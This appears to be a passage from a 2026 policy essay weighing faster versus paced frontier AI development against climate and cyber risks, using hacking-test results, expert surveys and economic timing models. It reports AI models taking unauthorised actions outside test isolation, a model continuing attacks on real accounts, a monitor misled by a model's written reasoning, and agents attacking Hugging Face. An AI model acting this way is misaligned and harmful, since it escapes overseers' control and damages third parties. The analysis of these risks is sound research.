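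The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier tests had included a deliberate weakness for the models to find, but this one did not. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
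|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The number of runs is small, but the result is hard to attribute to luck, since even a model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in 12 runs in a row only about once in 20 attempts. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, time and cost both fell by more than 60%. The institute's chief executive said it had expected the test to last much longer. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

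The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards. An ordinary customer therefore couldn't count on the public version to break into a company's network. A security team might have noticed the intrusion during those 15 hours, but many small firms have nobody watching their networks at night. Safeguards protect the public only as long as attackers can't remove them or obtain a model without them.

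The $168 price may matter as much as the skill. Grey and Segerie argue that AI removes bottlenecks, so that one determined person might do what once required a team of experts. Far more people have $168 than have the skill to break into a well-secured company, and most people with that skill have well-paid legal jobs.

Criminals already use AI. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, and judges each case by how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of the harm. Anthropic considers AI's discovery of new software flaws in bulk, the main worry of many commentators, less dangerous than attackers' ability to carry out all the stages of an attack faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. If Anthropic is right, models well below the frontier can also do considerable harm, and slowing frontier development would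 not stop it.

### Attacks on power grids and ports

Misuse could worsen the crises that AI is supposed to relieve. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017, the NotPetya malware stopped work at port terminals run by the shipping company Maersk, which put its losses at up to $300 million. Neither attack needed AI. With its help, more people could carry out such attacks, though how many more is unclear.

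In the earlier example, stronger models prevented 5% of the $184 billion that supply chain disruptions cost businesses in a year, a gain of about $9 billion. If attackers used the same models to cause 5% more disruption, the whole gain would disappear.

Defenders can use the models too. American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* reports that JPMorganChase joined Project Glasswing, a group of companies that test Anthropic's Mythos models on their own systems to see what weaknesses the models find. Anthropic uses its models to find and repair weaknesses in its own test environments. It also had Claude review 9.2 million records of model activity for signs of further break-ins, far more than its staff could have read.

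Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how thoroughly the defenders search and how quickly they make repairs. Suppose a network has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and an AI search has a 90% chance of finding each. If the defender searches once and repairs what it finds, two flaws remain on average, and an attacker with the same model still gets in about 85% of the time. After three searches, the attacker's chance is below 2%. At Zero Energy's median cost, three searches would cost about $500. (The example assumes that a model which misses a flaw once is no more likely to miss it the next time.)

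So cheap AI could make careful companies safer than they are today, but making the repairs is difficult. Some equipment in power stations and ports runs for decades, and its owners may have to wait for a planned shutdown to change its software. If a utility makes repairs once a year while a stronger model comes out every few months, attackers will often have a model that finds flaws the utility hasn't fixed. Slower AI development would help this utility even if the models eventually became just as capable. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

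Restrictions can also hurt defenders. When the US government issued the order that American Banker describes, Anthropic shut down all access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version with built-in safeguards. Companies that were using Mythos to look for their own weaknesses lost it too. A rule that limited access for everyone except defenders would avoid much of this harm, although somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender.

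### Is it reassuring that so little damage has occurred?

A sceptic can fairly say that these incidents are a weak reason to slow AI down. The false tip ended up as spam. The worst break-ins happened in exercises where people had told the models to hack something, switched off the safeguards and left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found only four incidents of that severity. No model in these four incidents pursued a goal of its own, coordinated with other agents or hid what it had done. Anthropic believes that isolating the environments properly would have prevented all four, and that Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the three it has studied in depth.

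Much of this is right. The incidents are weak evidence that AI will soon escape human control, and better containment is a less burdensome remedy than a general slowdown. But luck also limited the damage. The research model that stopped attacking when it recognised real accounts continued in most of Anthropic's reruns. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. The company's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

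A short record without disasters is also weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. If AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, any given year would still have a 95% chance of passing without one. Someone who began the year thinking the annual risk was equally likely to be 5% or zero should, if no catastrophe occurred, end it still giving 5% a probability of about 49%. For harms this rare, people have to rely on other evidence, including expert judgement.

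### What 272 experts expect by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from privacy violations to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own.

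For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level was catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. They divided the points once for business as usual, where nobody takes further measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario where governments and companies take practical and cost-effective measures.

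| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with the measures, each of the 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance for environmental harm from AI itself remained at 12%, as high as for weapons and cyberattacks.

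Huang dismisses forecasts of AI catastrophe, and this survey has serious weaknesses. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting. Some nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI are probably more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. Between 34 and 163 respondents assessed each risk. Saeri and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but a 12% estimate would meet that standard even if the platforms' estimate were 1.2%.

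Forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. These figures don't directly contradict the survey, because the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths.

The percentages can't simply be combined either, because the risks are probably correlated. An attack with an AI-designed virus, for instance, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues therefore warn against treating the 24 risks as independent, which would give a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe if each risk had a 5% chance.

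The definition of catastrophe is also so broad that some experts may have pictured large financial losses and others mass death. US government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would amount to over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. The memory shortage alone cost buyers about $47 billion in three months. At that rate, it would pass the threshold in less than seven months, although few people would call it a catastrophe.

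The difference matters a great deal for premise 4. In the first example of the inequality, faster development prevented 1 GtCO2e of emissions, which is worth $84 billion at the social cost of carbon in DICE with weak climate policy. If the catastrophe costs $100 billion, faster development would have to raise its probability by 84 percentage points to cancel that benefit. If it costs $10 trillion, 0.84 points is enough. So a person who accepts the survey's 12% still needs to know how bad the experts expected the catastrophe to be before judging whether speed is worthwhile.

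Nobody asked the experts how much of the risk comes from speed, either. The nearest figure is for competition between developers, which the questionnaire described as a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. The experts estimated that practical measures would cut that risk by more than half, so they apparently think much of the danger from racing is avoidable. But the questionnaire didn't specify any measures, so they might have had quite different ones in mind. They also answered before the incidents and the Zero Energy test of 2026, which might have changed their estimates.

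### Removing hacking material from the training data

If developers could remove a model's dangerous abilities and keep the rest, the world could have the benefits of faster development with much less of the risk. They might try this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Suppose this lowers a new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. That would still be far above the previous model's 30%.

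The removal would then take away only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Such a small effect is plausible because hacking depends heavily on general programming and problem-solving skill, so a model may still work out an attack it has never read about.

Still, a small reduction in success rate can matter in a long attack. If an attack had ten steps, each as hard as the average task in the test, a model that succeeds 90% of the time would complete all ten in 35% of attempts. At 80%, it would do so in only 11%. But an attacker who can easily try again won't mind a lower success rate. The previous model would almost never have completed all ten steps.

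The method also offers less protection if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as some companies do. Anyone with enough computing power can then train the model further, perhaps on the material the developer left out. The developer also can't watch for misuse of copies on other people's computers or block the people using them, as it could with customers if it had kept the weights private.

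Leaving out such material might therefore reduce the risk somewhat without slowing development. Other precautions take more time. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It now requires testing partners to isolate their environments and monitor runs in real time, and it has built a system that stops a model that tries to break out. About 150 product engineers also moved to security, reliability and privacy work, though most of that effort came before the July incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI has taken similar steps, such as slowing some releases, but that neither company is stopping development.

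## Bostrom's timing models: when faster development lowers total risk

The world faces dangers that don't come from AI, such as nuclear war. If very advanced AI could end them, each year without it would carry a risk of its own. Δp, the increase in the probability of catastrophe from faster development in the inequality given earlier, could then be negative, though it was positive in every example so far. If it were negative, faster development would make people safer even if it saved no carbon.

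The best theoretical argument for faster development draws heavily on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It concerns superintelligence, or AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Most versions are about existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk grows with the time spent in a situation, as the chance of an asteroid strike does. A step risk comes from making a transition, however long it takes.

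Suppose a family lives below a cracked dam and can escape only by crossing a river. Living there is a state risk, because the longer they stay, the more likely the dam is to burst while they're there. Crossing the river is a step risk, and waiting makes it safer only if the family uses the time to build a better boat.

Launching a superintelligence would be like the crossing. It might go badly wrong, but if it went well, the AI might help people avoid wars and stop epidemics. Safety research is the better boat. The dam is the background hazard, meaning the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than AI.

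### What a year's wait has to achieve

Let p₀ be the chance of an AI catastrophe if the launch is now, and p₁ the chance if it is a year later. Let b be the part of the year's background hazard that a successful AI would have removed. Humanity survives an immediate launch with probability 1 − p₀. If it waits, it has to survive both the year and the launch, so waiting is better if

(1 − b) × (1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

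which rearranges to

p₀ − p₁ > b × (1 − p₁)

The right side is never more than b, so waiting a year improves the odds of survival if it lowers the chance of AI catastrophe by more than the background hazard that AI would have removed that year. Hazards that AI would leave in place don't affect this comparison, because people face them either way.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated many of these risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses his estimates to test the rule.

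| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| All natural causes, such as asteroids | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| AI that pursues the wrong goals | 1 in 10 | |

If AI would remove the whole climate hazard, waiting a year has to lower the chance of AI catastrophe by only 0.001 percentage points to be worthwhile. A drop from 10% to 9.9% would be a hundred times that. McAleese guesses that a year of safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is about 300 times the yearly total for all the state risks he counts.

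That guess is weak. McAleese put the risk from a superintelligence launched in 2022 at 50% and supposed that researchers would need about 50 years to remove it. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Ord's figures are also one person's judgement. But the gap is so wide that, if climate change were the only other danger, waiting would still lower total risk even if McAleese's and Ord's estimates were each off by a factor of ten in the direction that favours speed.

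The dangers of other new technologies are a much better reason to hurry. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and from other or unforeseen man-made dangers add up to about 8% over the century, or 0.08% a year. If superintelligence came first, it might help people handle those technologies safely. But McAleese notes that hurrying leaves less time to make the AI itself safe. He prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, a policy Bostrom calls differential technological development. For example, governments might restrict research on deadlier viruses while paying for faster vaccine development.

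### Does climate change make other dangers worse?

A war over water could do far more damage than the drought that started it. Suppose warming makes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the other man-made dangers each 10% more likely. That would add about 0.8 percentage points of risk over the century, or 0.008 a year, which is eight times Ord's direct estimate. If failures in food and fuel supply doubled the total risk from climate change, it would be a little under 0.02% a year. To offset that risk, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.98%, which is still a small reduction.

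Greenhouse gases also accumulate, so a year's delay in cutting them adds to the danger for decades. The rule above omits this because it includes only the hazard during the year of waiting. But if one year's delay raised the whole century's climate risk by 2%, that would add only 0.002 percentage points on Ord's estimate.

Climate change could also make AI more dangerous. McAleese expects that worse relations between countries would intensify technological competition, and that people suffering from severe warming might be "desperate to try anything that might solve the problem". This is a good reason to cut emissions, but not to build AI faster, because haste is part of the danger he describes.

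AI also may not remove the climate hazard. McAleese says that an aligned superintelligence (one that shares its makers' goals) would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. But it might know how to replace every coal plant and still fail to persuade the owners to close them. In the DICE-AI model, AI-driven growth also makes the world warmer. If that model is right, the climate part of b is negative, and each year without AI slightly reduces the climate danger.

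The step from today's models to superintelligence is also uncertain. Releasing the next chatbot a year early ends other dangers sooner only if it makes superintelligence arrive earlier.

### Catastrophes short of extinction

A comparison of existential risks leaves out most of what people fear from climate change. A famine that killed 50 million people would be one of the worst events in history, but it would not be existential because humanity would recover. A comparison could reasonably include such disasters too, and the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed included them when they assessed AI.

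We can restate the rule in lives. Suppose climate change kills a million people a year and AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. With 8 billion people alive, a million deaths equals the expected deaths from a 0.0125% chance of extinction, which is more than twelve times Ord's figure. If a year of safety research lowered the chance of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points, launching at once would now be slightly better than waiting.

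But AI can also cause disasters short of extinction. If the same year's wait lowered the chance of an AI-designed epidemic that kills 80 million people by one percentage point, it would save 800,000 lives on average, nearly as many as the million lost to climate change. Counting smaller catastrophes makes the climate case for speed stronger than it looks on Ord's figures, but not strong enough to settle the matter. Anyone who also cares about future generations has a further reason to wait, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

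### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a much stronger case for speed by counting deaths from illness and ageing as part of the background hazard. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, who may die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. Around 170,000 people die every day, mostly from illness and ageing, and superintelligence might find cures.

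Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people now alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years more. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once gives a longer expected life than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

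This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. On Bostrom's assumptions, the best time to launch is when the risk of AI catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ is the chance afterwards (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the AI risk. If the risk falls by a tenth of itself each year, the formula gives 18.6%. From a starting risk of 20%, reaching that level takes eight months. The table gives the best wait in other cases.

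| Yearly fall in AI risk, as a share of itself | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research progresses slowly, launching early is often better, because people die during the wait and waiting adds little safety. The wait is also short if progress is very fast, because the work is soon done.

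Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible and a pause between that point and its full release. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away by default and the initial risk is 20%. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years before full release. AGI would then launch 3.7 years ahead of the default date.

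This is a direct argument for faster development, but it depends on the pause. Bostrom says the leading developer is probably only months ahead, so competitors could catch up before a 1.3-year pause ended. If competition prevents the pause, AI is developed faster without the safety work that was meant to compensate. He also lists many ways an official pause could backfire, such as by moving the work to secret military projects, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

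### How much of Bostrom's case comes from climate change?

Almost none of the case for speed in Bostrom's model depends on climate change. His formula uses people's ordinary chance of dying, m₀, and climate change is a tiny part of that. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so even if climate change killed a million people a year, it would cause less than 2% of all deaths. In the example with a starting risk of 20%, subtracting Ord's climate hazard from m₀ lengthens the optimal delay of eight months by about one day.

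Suppose superintelligence removed only the climate hazard and did nothing about illness and ageing. The difference between m₀ and m₁ would then be 0.001 percentage points, and a launch would make sense only once the risk of AI catastrophe had fallen below 0.01%. At the same rate of safety progress, that would take more than 70 years. If the climate hazard were a hundred times as high as Ord thinks, it would still take about 30 years. Safety research probably can't sustain such steady progress for decades, so these waits are only illustrations. But they show that anyone who uses Bostrom's conclusion to defend a climate policy is relying on the hope of longer lives.

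Even for illness, the benefit may not depend on superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident of a treatment that would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. He accepts that weaker AI might help to find such a treatment but doesn't estimate how likely this is. A specialised tool for drug discovery could therefore weaken the case for hurrying to superintelligence, much as specialised weather models weaken the climate case for it.

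The formula also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. With m₀ at 1 in 40, 2.5% of people die in the first year, but the actual yearly toll of 62 million deaths is about 0.75% of the world's population. The formula is too high because it gives everyone the same risk every year, while real death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply in old age. Using 0.75% instead lengthens the best wait in the example from eight months to about 11 years. The real figure would be somewhat shorter, since the people now alive would be getting older, but still much longer than eight months.

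### Should only people now alive count?

Many of Bostrom's critics reject his person-affecting view. In the online discussion of the paper, one argues that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another says that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as long and healthy lives for themselves.

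Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live, which favours speed, and that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethical view. This is a fair defence of the paper as an exercise, but it leaves the main question open because he put off analysing existential risk until later work. In a 2003 paper, he found that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and waiting makes their existence more likely.

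In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even bigger gambles. An elderly head of an AI company might therefore want to launch earlier than would be best for the world. But age needn't decide a person's view. Häggström is 58, so in Bostrom's model he has more to gain from speed than a student does. Yet in *full speed ahead* he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, and he calls arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

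### Charles Jones on growth and the risk of extinction

In economic models, climate damage is mostly lost income, so the climate case for speed needs an estimate of how much danger is worth accepting to become richer. The economist Charles Jones provides one in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where he asks when society should keep developing AI that could raise living standards enormously but might also kill everyone.

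In the 2023 working-paper version, AI raises yearly consumption growth from 2% to 10%, but adopting it carries a one-time risk of extinction. The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, while if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

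| What AI delivers | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The figures for wealth alone are low because being alive is worth much more to people than extra wealth. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Put the wellbeing of an average American today at 6 units. If γ is 2, even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, while dying would lower it to 0. The value of longer lives doesn't level off in this way, because longer lives and extinction both change how long people live.

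In Jones's model, AI's climate benefits justify very little risk. If AI permanently eliminated the 3.12% loss of output that DICE projects at 3°C of warming, people could consume about 3.2% more. With γ = 2, that gain would justify at most a 0.5% chance of extinction. Faster development would only bring the gain forward, and getting it two years earlier would justify a chance of about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. These figures leave out deaths from heat and hunger, but they also assume, unrealistically, that AI prevents all economic damage from climate change.

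Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result with a different model. If γ is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is best in some cases. A more basic weakness for comparing risks is that Jones's model includes ordinary deaths but no risk of extinction from causes other than AI.

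### Trammell and Aschenbrenner on the danger of standing still

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their key premise is that at least one dangerous technology already exists, so a world that stops developing isn't safe. They argue that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero, and may be high.

The 2024 version gives two reasons why faster progress could lower risk. The world spends less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones. People also get rich sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Existential risk might therefore rise and then fall as economies grow, as some kinds of air pollution have done.

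Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has to pass through ten levels of technology and spends ten years at each. A state risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 10% over those 100 years. A step risk of 0.5% for each move to a new level adds about 5%, bringing the total to roughly 15%. If progress doubles in speed, the state risk halves to about 5% and the step risk stays the same, so the total falls to about 10%.

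But this assumes that hurrying doesn't make each step more dangerous. If doubling the speed also doubled the risk of each step, the step risk would rise to 10% and the total would be 15% again. The safest speed would be about 1.4 times the original. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, the paper accepts that faster growth increases the risk from transitions if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate then has an upper limit, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

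Anthropic had trouble with training tasks that it produced too fast to check, which is some evidence that haste makes each step of frontier AI development more dangerous. The assumption that each step is equally safe at any speed fails if a company has to skip checks to move faster.

If all of the danger is state risk, speeding through a dangerous period lowers the risk however high the danger peaks, because halving the time spent at the peak halves the risk there. But if safety measures need a fixed number of years to work, faster progress brings the danger before the protection. In that case, a reader in an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's work is right to object that speeding through is a bad idea if the danger peaks high enough.

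The most important limit of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument is that it concerns acceleration across all sectors, which brings vaccines sooner along with engineered viruses, and flood defences along with oil rigs. If only frontier AI speeds up, its dangers may arrive before the protections that other sectors would have provided. So someone could accept the whole argument for economic growth and still want AI companies to slow down.

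Even faster general scientific progress may not lower the overall risk of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a programme that brings both science and dangerous technologies forward by one year. Based on forecasters' estimates of extinction risk, the programme would also have to cut the yearly risk by about 2% to make extinction less likely overall. By comparison, a year of science typically cuts ordinary death rates by about 0.26%.

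Whether richer societies will spend more on safety also depends on politics. A participant in a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier model pointed out that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Fear of competitors may do the same to AI companies, even though they have plenty of money for safety.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on learning before adopting

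The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a different reason to wait in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They assume that a new technology could bring large benefits and large harms, and that society learns about the harms over time. According to Jones's summary, delaying adoption can be best if the harms are hard to reverse.

Suppose a country could let an AI system run its power grid for 20 years. If the system is sound, it saves $10 billion a year. But there is a 20% chance of a hidden flaw, in which case it saves nothing and does $100 billion of permanent damage. Adopting it now is worth $140 billion on average. If a year of testing would reveal the flaw, waiting is worth $152 billion, because the country loses one year's savings but avoids the damage. If the flaw would instead cost only $10 billion before engineers switched the system off, adopting now would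 be worth $158 billion, so the country shouldn't wait.

A government that followed this reasoning would adopt AI first where mistakes are easy to undo. An airline can stop using an AI contrail forecast the next morning, so there is little reason to delay those forecasts, but a grid operator should be much slower to give AI control. Carbon emissions are also hard to reverse, so the same reasoning supports cutting them before anyone knows exactly how much damage they will do, and it counts against delaying AI tools that would cut them safely.

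However, waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime, and some harms may not appear until people use a system. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute found the 2026 incidents by running models on difficult tasks, and they would have learned less during a complete halt. The argument is also about adoption, so it doesn't show that companies should develop new models more slowly. A company could build a stronger model quickly, then study it in isolation for a year before releasing it, which is close to what Bostrom recommends. But an unreleased model can still do harm if the isolation fails, as it did in Anthropic's tests.

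## Proposals to pace frontier AI: what a year of delay would cost the climate

Bostrom's plan to build AGI quickly and then pause depends on somebody making the pause happen. In 2026 several groups proposed ways to do so. The letter that more than 1,300 AI employees signed in July asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A week later a nonprofit research group set out how the United States could begin on its own, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It offers four options:

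1. A temporary pause. Companies stop improving their strongest models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power on outside customers.
2. Minimum shares. Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers, for example, and 25% on safety research that they publish. A company that secretly used the safety share to build stronger models would have to give the results to its competitors.
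3. Older models for AI research. Companies may use a model to help develop AI only if it finished training at least nine months ago.
4. A cap on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and the government sets a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The group would start with the simplest option and move towards the fourth, using either the second or the third on the way. It thinks a cap on risk would be best if done well, because a company could go faster whenever it found a safer method. But a cap relies on the assessors' judgement, and a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. The 1% limit is also very lax. The group points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It defends the 1% limit by saying that even this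 might be extremely hard to achieve.

The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether to start pacing now.

### Would existing climate tools keep running?

Under the first three options, customers keep the models they already have. A shipping company could keep using a language model to read customs records, and it might even get better service. In Gan's model, described below, unrestrained companies give customers 45% of their computing power, so a 70% minimum would be a large increase. The fourth option could force a company to withdraw a model, but only if that model were part of the danger.

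Contrail and hurricane forecasts would also continue, since they don't come from frontier models. But a carelessly written rule could still make them harder to improve. Google builds both frontier models and hurricane models, and if the rule made it use all its computing power to serve outside customers, it couldn't train the next hurricane model on its own chips. Exempting small training runs would solve this, because the hurricane model needs little computing power.

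An international pause is riskier for existing tools. The AI Futures Project warns that if countries had to start one without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, because inspectors would have no other way to check that nobody was training a stronger model. Climate and logistics software would then have to share the remaining chips with everything else. Developing ways to verify what chips are doing would avoid most of this disruption.

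### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

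Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because models increasingly help to build their successors. The second is the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

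Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, so the AI Futures Project's first option goes further than he wants.

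Anthropic has begun to pace its own development on a small scale. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

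Like Huang and Schmidt, Amodei has a stake in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A rule that held every company to the same speed could protect the leader's position. But the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, although they would presumably like to overtake Anthropic.

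It is also unclear what companies would be agreeing to, a problem Leicht (2026) raises in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that this measure does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much better at hacking.

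### Gan's model of a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government that paces AI might want to promise two things: that the danger will stay below some ceiling, and that the delay won't be long enough for a rival country to catch up. Gan asks when it can keep both promises. In his model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its monthly risk is

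(h + k × g) × e^(−S)

where h is the state risk of running the present model for a month, k the step risk of each unit of progress, g the progress made that month, and S the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the risk. Slowing down reduces g but leaves h as it was, so a long delay is useful mainly if S grows in the meantime.

In Gan's main scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to beating the best human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. The ceiling is about 4.9% a month for three leading companies combined, and no stage of progress may be delayed by more than 12 months.

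Without any safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times this ceiling, so it has to halve almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months, so the task looks feasible. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan supposes, the work takes 34 months, and no rule can both keep the risk under the ceiling and meet the 30-month deadline.

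Under one rule that does keep them, companies spend the whole first year on safety research, then follow their original development schedule a year late. Their computing power has quadrupled by then, so the schedule takes only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest goes to safety research. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, even if safety research is just 69% as productive as in the main scenario.

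Gan estimates that customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, so a company that relied on a frontier model to schedule wind-turbine repairs would need an alternative for that time. The percentage is low because AI services grow so fast in the model that the first two years contribute only about 7% of the five-year total. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, a milder rule that stops service for seven and a half months also leaves a risk of 8%, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

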